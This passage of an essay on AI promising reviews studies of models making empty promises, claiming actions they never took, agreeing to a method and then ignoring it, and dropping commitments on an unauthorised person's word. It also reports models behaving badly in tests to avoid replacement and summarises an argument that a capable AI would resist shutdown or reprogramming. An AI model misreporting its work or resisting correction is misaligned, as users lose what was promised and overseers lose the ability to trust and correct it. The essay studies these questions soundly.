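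Without tools or information about when they would run, the small models failed in 45.9% of their replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. OpenAI's more capable GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, because it usually said it couldn't do what the user wanted. With a scheduler, the small models' failure rate fell to 14.8%. They didn't use the scheduler for about 8% of the promises that needed it, compared with about 1% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

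The small models' failure rate depended heavily on the type of request. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates. Including a version of the test in which the models played customer-service agents, the models failed on 51.7% of the template requests, 26.2% of requests based on voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer support. The researchers also searched logs of real chatbot conversations for suitable requests but kept none, since people mostly asked chatbots to write things. So 45.9% is not an estimate of how often users receive empty promises.

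The figure also depends on an automated judge, GPT-6.1 Sol. When people labelled 300 of the small models' replies, they confirmed only 69% of the failures the judge had flagged. It tended to treat a polite refusal or a request for more details as an empty promise. If every such disagreement counts in the models' favour, their failure rate is still at least 31.5%. The comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol is less reliable, because that model marked its own replies and ran with different settings.

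The researchers then tried three ways of preventing these failures. They told the models when they could run and what they could remember, instructed them never to promise an action without using the right tool, or had the judge check each reply and made the model rewrite any that failed. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the small models.

| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of requests the model could have met, with a scheduler |
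|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it changed only the words of a reply and never added the missing tool call. A user who wanted a reminder was told truthfully that none was coming, which is better than a false promise but still leaves the user without a reminder.

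If Ruth offers Sam a lift knowing she has no car, she deceives him, but if she hasn't noticed that someone stole her car an hour ago, she is only mistaken. A model that nobody has told how it runs seems closer to the mistaken Ruth. Telling the small models how they run did help, but more than half of their failures when they had no tools remained, so ignorance isn't the whole explanation.

### Remembering at the right moment

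Even if the assistant can run on Friday and has the note, it still has to act on it at the right time, an ability psychologists call prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) measures this ability in AI agents with a test adapted from one designed for people. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it chooses what to do in an everyday scene, such as making breakfast, and decides whether any earlier task is now due. A task might be to take medication at nine in the evening, or to book an appointment when a slot opens.

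Their score penalises an agent both for missing tasks and for doing things that aren't due. If TP is the number of due tasks it does, FP the number of things it does that aren't due, and FN the number of due tasks it misses, then

score = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose ten tasks fall due, and an agent does eight of them along with four that weren't due. Its score is 16/22, or about 73%. An agent that tried every task at every step wouldn't miss any that were due, but it would score badly because it would also try many that weren't.

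The eight models averaged 65.1% in the most successful setup, which let the agent turn on periodic prompts to check for new information, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. Models did worse on tasks carried over from an earlier day, which most resemble Monday's promise to Sam. They did no more than half of these in any setup, though the week contained only seven. They also correctly handled no more than half of the tasks that someone had cancelled or changed. Prompting agents every 30 minutes didn't solve the problem, and they did 489 things that weren't due, compared with 178 when they could choose whether to have prompts.

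*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can have the information it needs and still not act on it. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things and then writes that he has arrived. A good assistant would remind him about the cello. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o directly about facts like this, it answered at least 98% of questions correctly, even after 100,000 tokens of conversation. But it gave the needed reminder unprompted in over 90% of the shortest conversations and under 40% of the longest.

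Newer models that reasoned at length gave more warnings, including many unnecessary ones. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 gave 98% of the necessary warnings in the shorter conversations. When the user had already dealt with the danger, it responded correctly only 44% of the time.

These users hadn't asked for a warning, and the assistant hadn't promised one. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit request on tasks like the one about the cello, GPT-4.1's rate of giving the warning rose from 57% to 100% in shorter conversations, and from 32% to 81% in conversations of 40,000 tokens. Even with the request, the rate in the longer conversations was only 41% if the user asked for something else when the warning was due.

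So a note in the assistant's memory gives Sam little assurance unless something also makes the assistant act on it. A scheduler that starts the assistant on Friday and shows it the note would solve much of this problem, just as an alarm clock helps Ruth.

### Taking the wrong person's word

A promisee, unlike a bystander, can release the promisor. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether models respect this difference in a simulated company chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the shared assistant to book a meeting room called Maple once the agenda is final, and it replies that it will. The researchers wrote this reply so that every model started from the same promise. Other people then chat and ask the assistant for things. Someone may also cancel the booking before an automatic message announces that the agenda is final.

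The cancellation might come from Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a software bot. It may be direct, a hint that the room won't be needed, or a report that Alice no longer wants it. In one version, Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all. Combining these variations with different tasks, wordings and delays produced 1,440 episodes, and the researchers used three quarters of them for their results.

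An assistant can mistakenly carry out a promise after Alice has released it from the promise, or drop the promise because someone who had no right to cancel it said to. An assistant that never cancelled anything would always make the first mistake and never the second, so a fair test has to measure both. The table gives the rate of each mistake, with and without a paragraph telling the model who may cancel.

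| Model | Acts after a valid release: no rule / rule | Drops the promise on the wrong person's word without asking: no rule / rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% / 62% | 18% / 13% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% / 43% | 19% / 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% / 25% | 61% / 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% / 8% | 64% / 21% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% / 49% | 58% / 24% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% / 0% | 28% / 1% |

The small Qwen model carried out the promise in 69% of runs even when Alice herself had cancelled it. In the transcripts, it acknowledged her message, then booked the room a few turns later when the agenda was final. It seems to have lost track of the cancellation rather than rejected it.

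The larger Qwen model and gpt-6.1-sol kept track of what people had said but obeyed people who weren't entitled to cancel the promise. Without the rule, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, when an ordinary colleague directly told them to. Some of this may not be obedience, since the larger Qwen model also dropped 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled, and gpt-6.1-sol dropped 17%. Llama dropped 64% of uncancelled promises, so its high rate in the table probably reflects forgetting. Part of the problem was one badly specified task, which asked for an announcement to be posted but didn't include the text.

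Most models also obeyed a colleague who revived a booking that Alice had cancelled. Without the rule, gpt-6.1-sol obeyed in 8% of runs, and the others in 67% to 100%.

It isn't always obvious what the assistant should have done. Some companies let managers cancel their staff's requests, and Wei and colleagues marked models down for obeying a manager only if they had given the models the rule. Even an ordinary colleague may know something that Alice doesn't, but then the assistant should ask Alice, which would have taken one message.

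The rule said that only the person who made the request, or someone she named, could cancel it, and told the assistant to check with her if anyone else tried. It largely corrected the larger models, which now asked Alice before dropping a promise. It did much less for small models that acted after Alice had released them, because knowing who can cancel a request does little to help a model that has forgotten the cancellation. It made gpt-6-luna more likely to act after being released.

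The researchers tested whether it would help to give models a record of whom each promise was owed to. With the record, Gemma still acted on a promise after being validly released from it in 74% of runs, up from 53% without it. The record still listed the promise to Alice as open after she had cancelled it. When the researchers added a line saying that she had released the assistant, the rate fell to 32%.

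They also let five of the models keep a ledger of their own promises and update it after each message. With the ledger but without the rule, the small Qwen model acted after a valid release in only 6% of runs, Gemma in 4% and gpt-6-luna in none. Llama still did so in 24%. But in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs, the models also recorded cancellations by people who had no standing to cancel, and then dropped the promises. Combining the ledger with the rule worked better. For gpt-6-luna, it raised the share of fully correct responses from 49% with the rule alone to 83%. The other four models also improved, but by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

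Like Ruth's diary, the ledger can't change what is owed. If a colleague says "don't bother" and the assistant records the promise as "released", Alice still has whatever claim she had before. To keep a correct record, the assistant has to know who can cancel a promise as well as what people have said. These episodes were scripted, most were run only once, and the models had not made the promises themselves.

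### Going back on an announcement

People may break a promise because they gain by it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for this in six simple games. In one game, each player decides whether to volunteer. Volunteers get nothing. Anyone who doesn't volunteer gets $1 if somebody else does, but loses $5 if nobody does. The researchers told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do.

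On average, the models' choices differed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The experiment is weak evidence that the models lied or broke promises, although Shi and colleagues describe these choices in those terms.

The main problem is that the researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them, so that every model would face the same situations. A model read that it had announced it would volunteer, although it had never chosen to. The announcement is like the prankster's entry in Ruth's diary. If she ignored that entry, we would learn nothing about whether she keeps her promises.

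Shi and colleagues argue that models that depart even from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own. They didn't test this, and it could easily be false. Their experiment covered every combination of announcements, including some that no sensible player would choose. A model that chose its own announcement might announce what it already meant to do and then do it. Or it might announce whatever would mislead the others most, which would make its own announcements less reliable than the assigned ones.

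A simple calculation suggests how little hold the assigned announcements had. Three of the games offer two choices, and the other three offer six. Suppose a model ignores its own announcement completely, and each possible announcement comes up equally often. Its choice will differ from its announcement half the time in the games with two choices and five times out of six in the others. Averaged over the six games, this is

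(3 × 1/2 + 3 × 5/6) / 6 = 2/3.

GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% whether the group had three, four or five players, as we would expect if it ignored what the researchers said it had announced. The average of 56.6% isn't far below this, though the lower rates of some models suggest that the announcements influenced them somewhat.

It is also doubtful that the announcements were promises. Nobody asked for them or accepted them, and there was no statement in the prompt that they were binding. The model was also given the goal of maximising its payout. An announcement like this is closer to "I'm planning to drive" than to "I promise to drive you".

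Many of the changes from what models had announced harmed nobody. If all the players have announced that they will volunteer, for example, one of them can back out and gain $1 while the others lose nothing. Models took opportunities to gain without making the group worse off 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when they could gain only at the group's expense. This difference suggests that something besides the model's own payout affected its choice, although the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games.

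Another model assessed the explanations that accompanied 20,428 of these choices. For most of the nine models, more than half of the explanations showed little or no awareness of departing from an announcement. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that the models pursued the payout without reflecting on their promises. But the prompt called only for brief reasoning, and a model that had made no promise had little reason to mention one.

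In the human trust games, by contrast, players chose whether to promise, and keeping the promise cost them money. A comparable test for language models would let them write their own messages to someone who then decides whether to trust them.

### Agreeing to a method and ignoring it

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) reports cases in which the models themselves said what they would do. A user asks an assistant to check 50 files by opening each one separately. The assistant agrees, then processes them all with a single command. In the default version of this test, none of six models followed the method in any of 60 sessions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions and ignored it each time.

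This looks more like a broken promise than anything in the games, because the model gave its own word and could have kept it. But the result depends on how the user worded the request. When the instructions explicitly ruled out processing the files together, four of the six models complied in at least 90% of sessions, though GPT-4o never did. A single correction also fixed the default version in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. Models newer than these, which date from 2024 and 2025, may behave differently.

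Shin blames training that rewards what a model writes and ignores what it does. If two models write the same reassuring reply but only one opens the files, such training rewards both equally. That explains how a gap between words and actions could arise, but it doesn't support Shin's claim that the gap is inevitable, because the dishonest model gains no advantage. Some of the results fit the explanation. Models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions that required it, and reasons are visible in the text. When told to hide personal information before analysing a file, they did so in only 4% of sessions. They had no command for handling files together in those sessions, so the temptation to use one can't be the cause.

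Shin also asked nine people to judge from the assistant's text alone whether it had followed the method. A majority of them failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which it had. Similarly, if the assistant sent Sam a confident review on Friday, he would need a record of which files it had opened to find out whether it had read every chapter.

### What reliable performance would show

If next year's assistant passed all these tests, Sam would have good reason to rely on it, but that wouldn't show that the assistant was bound by its promises. A service that nobody can stop will send its message on Friday without owing it to anyone. Failing the tests wouldn't show that the assistant wasn't bound, either, because people are bound even by the promises they break.

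An assistant's pattern of behaviour is more informative than its success rate. Someone who understands a promise to Alice stops when Alice releases them, carries on when a bystander tells them not to bother, and asks Alice when unsure. With the rule, gpt-6.1-sol came close to this pattern. It never acted after a valid release, and it consulted Alice every time someone reported that she had cancelled. This is some evidence that a model can keep track of who has authority over a task, as a promisor must.

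The model did need a paragraph of instructions first, but a new employee might also have to ask who can cancel a room booking. The bigger problem is that the model may have been following the company's rule without treating anything as owed to Alice. If the company changed the instructions to let anyone cancel, the same model might cancel her booking if a stranger asked.

The experiment also can't show whether the promise affected what the assistant did. Alice always made a request and the assistant always agreed, so a model that simply did what its users asked would have behaved the same way. Woike and Kanngiesser avoided this problem with people by including a control group that made no promise. Researchers could run a similar test on an assistant by having Alice and Bob ask for equally useful things, with the assistant promising only Alice and later having time for only one of the tasks.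 If it regularly chose Alice's task, and stopped favouring it once she released it from the promise, the promise would be affecting its behaviour. Developers could have trained it to behave this way, so the result still wouldn't establish that it owed Alice anything.

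## Could people and AI systems owe each other the keeping of promises?

Sam's assistant promised him a review and didn't write one. If Ruth let him down, he could ring her and demand an explanation. If he complains to the assistant, it will probably apologise, but it may not remember making the promise. He could write to the company, but it may reply that it never promised to review anything.

### A promise with nobody behind it

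Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that complaints like Sam's may have no proper target. The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to Matthias, who applied it in 2004 to machines that learn. In one of his examples, a lift that learns to shorten waiting times leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift did. Critics reply that this was just an accident and nobody need be to blame. Löhr thinks promises are different, because a promise gives a particular person a claim on someone. His argument is roughly this:

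1. People can't make sense of what chatbots do without describing some of it as promising.
2. A promise gives the promisee a claim on whoever made it.
3. The chatbot doesn't seem able to owe anybody anything.
4. The company doesn't owe what the chatbot promised, since it couldn't predict or control that particular promise.
5. So the promisee has a claim, but there is nobody he has it against.

Most philosophers who discuss the problem reject step 4. They treat the chatbot as a proxy through which a person or company speaks. Philip Nickel, whom Löhr quotes, calls it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple cases. For example, if someone orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology.

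Löhr then imagines a more advanced Alexa that spends its first year adapting to its owner. It promises to buy a new product as soon as the product goes on sale, but doesn't. Amazon's technicians find no fault and remind the owner that the device is still learning. Amazon would have to answer for a defective device, but this one works as advertised. Löhr concludes that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. That would require a broader notion of responsibility, but he prefers this to saying that chatbots don't really speak.

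Step 4 is doubtful, because people can owe things they didn't control. A shopkeeper can't predict everything a new employee will tell customers, but if the employee promises a refund while serving at the till, the shop normally owes it. Amazon's warning that the device is still learning matters only because it affects what Amazon has led the owner to count on.

Step 1 doesn't show that anyone has promised, either. People say that a phone "wants" charging when they know it has no wants. If the company neither authorised the assistant's promise nor led Sam to think it had, and the assistant can't owe him anything, then perhaps nobody promised him a review. If the company designed its product to sound as if it were giving its word, Sam would still have a complaint that the company misled him.

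Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, worries about how language models affect promises between people. Suppose Ruth's email program writes "I'll drive you on Friday, I promise" and sends it to Sam under her name while she is at work. If a promise requires the speaker's intention, Sam can no longer safely assume that any emailed promise is genuine. Cousens suggests that an utterance is a promise because of its contribution to the "conversational score", a running record of what the conversation has established, and not because of what the speaker intended. This protects Sam, and it seems fair to Ruth, who let a program write for her. But the record has to include who made the commitment. Ruth's name on the email settles that in her case, but when a company's AI assistant writes "I promise", it is unclear whether the company is making a promise.

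### What courts and lawmakers have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

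Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its agents or representatives provided, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything there, and that customers didn't have to check one page against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

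The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer reasonable care but carelessly gave out misleading information, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal didn't decide that Air Canada or the chatbot had promised anybody a lower fare. A promise can bind without reliance, but Moffatt would have had no claim for negligent misrepresentation without relying on the chatbot. The decision is closer to Scanlon's weaker principles, which allow compensation, than to Principle F. The difference was small in practice because the tribunal measured the loss by the bereavement fare, and Moffatt got roughly what the chatbot had described.

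The tribunal also left open whether a contract could have protected the airline. Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff but never produced them. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

A Chinese court has considered a chatbot's promise more directly. In June 2025, according to the news site Sixth Tone, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he produced evidence that the campus didn't exist, it told him it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gives the court's reasons for finding no binding promise:

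- An AI system is not a person in Chinese civil law, so it can't declare a legally binding intention of its own.
- The chatbot wasn't the developer's agent or messenger, and there was no evidence that the developer had used it to convey an intention to pay compensation.
- Liang couldn't reasonably take the chatbot's output as a commitment by the developer, because such output is known to be unreliable.

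The court also found that the developer had taken reasonable care, partly because it had displayed prominent warnings that answers might be wrong.

Moffatt won and Liang lost, but the decisions are compatible. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares. The Chinese developer offered a chatbot for general conversation and hadn't suggested that it could make offers on the company's behalf. Similarly, a porter who promises a hotel guest a free month's stay has no authority to commit the hotel.

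*The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the legal idea of apparent authority to cases like these. Under this idea, whether a business is bound depends on what it led customers to believe the chatbot could do, not on what it had actually allowed. This accounts for promises better than the ground used in *Moffatt*. If a company's conduct gives customers good reason to think the chatbot speaks for it, the company should have to keep the chatbot's promises, even to someone who hasn't yet lost anything.

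Other lawyers reach a similar result without treating the chatbot as an agent. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) borrows an example from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. A dog fetches beer from a shopkeeper, who bills the dog's owner. If the dog starts making trips the owner never authorised, the owner still has to pay for them, although nobody thinks the dog has made a contract.

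The same reasoning applies when the customer is the one using the AI system. In *Artificial acceptance*, the British law firm Cripps advises that someone who uses an AI agent for a task involving contractual terms is bound by the terms the agent accepts, even if she never sees them.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can adopt. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the act of the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected.

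An optional article limits when the other side can rely on a surprising result. Suppose an airline's AI agent sells Sam a £400 ticket for £1. The sale counts as the airline's act, but Sam can't rely on it if the airline couldn't reasonably have expected the sale and Sam knew, or should have known, that the airline didn't expect it. He probably could rely on a sale at £350.

In August 2026, an American appeals court also attributed an AI agent's action to the person using it, though the case concerned access to computers, not contracts. Amazon had tried to stop an agent made by the company Perplexity from using Amazon's website on behalf of the agent's users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Ballard Spahr (2026) quotes the court's description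 of the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes".

None of these rules makes the AI system itself a promisor. Under them, either a person or company is responsible or, as in Hangzhou, nobody made a binding promise. Sam mostly wants a review or an explanation, and the company can give him either. Löhr could still say that the law misses the personal side of Sam's complaint, because he was dealing with the assistant.

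### Promising something to an AI system

Suppose Sam makes the promise instead. The assistant helped him with a difficult chapter, and he tells it, "When the book comes out, I promise to show you the reviews." It replies that it would love to see them. When the book comes out, Sam doesn't bother to show it the reviews.

The assistant could say whatever a promisee would say. It might tell Sam not to trouble himself, which looks like refusing his promise, or tell him months later that it doesn't mind, which looks like releasing him from it. But these words may not settle whether Sam is bound. Developers train assistants to be accommodating, so this one would probably release anybody who asked. It also can't complain that Sam has forgotten his promise unless it has a record of what he said and something prompts it to look.

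The more basic question is whether Sam's promise could matter to the assistant. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that chatbots have no interests, several theories imply that Sam owes the assistant nothing. It couldn't have the interest in authority that Owens's account relies on, or want to be assured, as Scanlon's Principle F requires. Sam also couldn't act for its sake, which Riedener and Schwind think a promisor must be able to do.

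Other theories more easily allow for promises between people and AI systems. Gilbert's requires a joint commitment, so an assistant that could jointly commit itself with Sam might be able to take part in a promise, whatever its interests. People could also extend the practice of promising to cover promises to AI systems, though on Rawls's view Sam would then wrong other people, not the assistant, by breaking a promise to it.

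A woman with dementia may be unable to accept a carer's promise to come back, but it can still be good for her that the carer does. The difficulty with Sam's assistant may be the reverse, because it can imitate acceptance perfectly while having nothing to gain or lose. That makes Sam's promise to it look more like Ruth's vow at her mother's grave.

Nobody has shown conclusively that AI systems lack interests, so Sam might reasonably show the assistant the reviews as a precaution, since it takes only a minute. That doesn't establish that he owes the assistant anything, and the argument for this precaution weakens as promises become harder to keep.

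### What Anthropic has undertaken

Companies that develop AI systems face more expensive choices, such as whether to keep or delete a model they withdraw. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops Claude, commits to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly or makes significant use of internally for at least as long as the company exists. It also commits to interviewing each model before retiring it and recording any preferences the model has about how Anthropic develops and uses later models, but not to acting on those preferences.

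The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went further than anything he had seen at other AI companies, but that much remained to be done. Anthropic's customer page *Model deprecations* still listed the commitment in August 2026.

It isn't obvious that Anthropic has promised the models anything. It published the commitment for everyone to read, and most of its reasons concern people. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. In tests with fictional scenarios, some models behaved badly to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hopes a gentler retirement will make this less likely. It lists the models' own welfare last and calls it the most speculative reason. The commitment therefore resembles a council's pledge to preserve an old building. Any duty the council has to keep that pledge is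 to residents rather than to the building.

Anthropic's dealings with Claude Opus 3 look more like a promise to a model. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. In its retirement interview, the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" without having to respond to a question. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Anthropic then announced that Opus 3 would publish weekly essays for at least three months. Staff would review the essays and could veto them, but would not edit them.

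This exchange has a request, a proposal and an acceptance. If Anthropic had stopped the essays after two weeks out of boredom, readers could have complained. Opus 3 would have had a complaint of its own only if it had some interest in writing them. Anthropic says it is uncertain about Claude's moral status, and that the context and how far a model trusts the company can bias its answers in interviews. This caution is sensible because Opus 3's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the blog was good for it.

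### Agreements that a court could enforce

If an AI system couldn't rely on people's goodwill, it might still rely on a court. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Their argument is about systems at least as capable as people that can pursue long-term plans, and doesn't assume that these systems are conscious. It goes like this:

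1. Such a system will probably have some goals that its owner doesn't share.
2. Under present law, the owner may shut it down or reprogram it, and will want to, since a replacement with better-matched goals would be more valuable.
3. The system can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act first.
4. Each side would therefore try to disable the other, although both would be better off at peace.
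5. A general promise of peace wouldn't help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, there would be nobody left to sue.
6. Courts could enforce small agreements, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease.
7. Each of these agreements benefits both sides, so the prospect of many more gives both a reason to keep the peace.

To illustrate step 7, suppose that disabling the other side is worth 10 to whoever does it, while peaceful trade is worth 1 a year to each side. A side then gains more by keeping the peace only if it expects to trade for more than ten years. The argument therefore depends on both sides expecting the trade to last. An AI system that expected its owner to reprogram it next month would have little reason to keep the peace, whatever contracts it had. Salib and Goldstein also have to show that people will still have something to sell. They argue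 that people may keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AI systems do every task better.

Salib and Goldstein reject another proposal, to give AI systems rights that protect their wellbeing, such as a right against arbitrary shutdown. They argue that people couldn't credibly promise to respect such rights as AI systems grew more powerful, because the rights benefit one side at the other's expense. A similar worry applies to contract rights, since a legislature that grants them can repeal them. Salib and Goldstein can answer that people would lose valuable trade by doing so. This reply appeals to incentives, as does Hume's explanation of why one farmer helps the other. Those incentives might lead both sides to keep their agreements, but they don't show that either side would wrong the other by breaking them.

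Salib and Goldstein say that present law would not enforce such contracts. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests a way around this. A company that wants AI systems to do some work signs a contract with a human, say Ruth. She publicly recommends that the systems do the work. If they do it, the company must pay her, and she can sue if it doesn't. She also promises the AI systems that she will spend the money as they ask.

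No court would enforce that last promise, so the AI systems would have to rely on Ruth's word instead of the company's. That could still be an improvement, because the systems can suggest people they trust, and Ruth, unlike the company, may have little to gain from cheating them. But as with the woman on the desert island, nobody could make her hand over the money. If she thought the AI systems had no interests, she might also doubt that keeping it wronged anyone.

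### Agreement from someone you can retrain

Suppose a developer asks a model to agree to unpleasant tests, and the model refuses. The developer retrains it and asks again, and it agrees. Surely the second answer doesn't give the developer permission to run the tests. The developer has removed the model's wish to refuse, whereas a mugger leaves his victim with that wish and makes it dangerous to act on.

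A model that agrees the first time, after ordinary training, is harder to judge. People's promises bind them even though they didn't choose their upbringing, but parents can't fix in advance how a daughter will answer one particular proposal twenty years later. A developer can try out the proposal and adjust the training before it officially asks. Even training on a different subject can change the model's answer, as Hao and Ho's dialogues about "I" changed answers about shutdown. So a model's agreement seems to count for less the more closely that answer was shaped for the developer's benefit.

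Retraining also threatens any promise the developer makes to the model. A developer that regretted its promise could train the model to say "I release you", and would then be no more bound than Hobbes's sovereign. Kanygina's answer for promises to oneself may help here too. If a release counts only when it reflects the promisee's own considered commitments, then one that the promisor has trained into the promisee doesn't count.

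Someone who bases promising on respect between equals might conclude that developers and models can't exchange promises. A model whose refusals its developer may train away lacks both the standing to refuse that Darwall requires and the lasting say that Shiffrin thinks a promise gives. This conclusion is persuasive about the present situation, but it doesn't follow from the developer's power alone. Ruth could drug Sam until he agreed to release her, but her promise still gives him a real claim because she isn't entitled to drug him. Developers, however, are generally entitled to retrain their models, and need to be able to correct dangerous ones. To exchange promises with a model, they would first have to accept a limit on retraining, such as not using it to obtain an agreement or a release.

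Sam's relationship with the assistant is different, because he can't retrain it. But the company could train it on Thursday to ignore what it promised him on Monday. The assistant would be like an employee whose employer can forbid her to do what she promised a customer. She can still make promises, but an honest promise would have to be conditional on her employer's permission.

One-sided duties require much less than an exchange of promises. Parents commit themselves to a newborn who can neither refuse nor promise anything back, and people hold adults to their promises to children more strictly than they hold children to theirs. Burgess imagines a similar path for AI agents, which people would treat first as artefacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals. On this view, a developer could owe it to a model to preserve its weights even if the model's agreement never counted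 for anything, provided the model has interests that preservation serves. The developer's greater power would make the commitment more useful, just as a parent's greater power makes promises to a child more useful.

Such a commitment still needs someone who can hold the developer to it. Anthropic's old models can't check that their weights are still stored, and if the company asked them to release it from its promise, it would be asking models it had trained. Like Parfit's young Russian, a developer would do better to give someone else the power to release it. It could make its promise to an outside body with the right to inspect the stored weights and to refuse to release the developer from the promise. The developer would then owe it to people to preserve the models, and they could demand this whether or not the models have interests.
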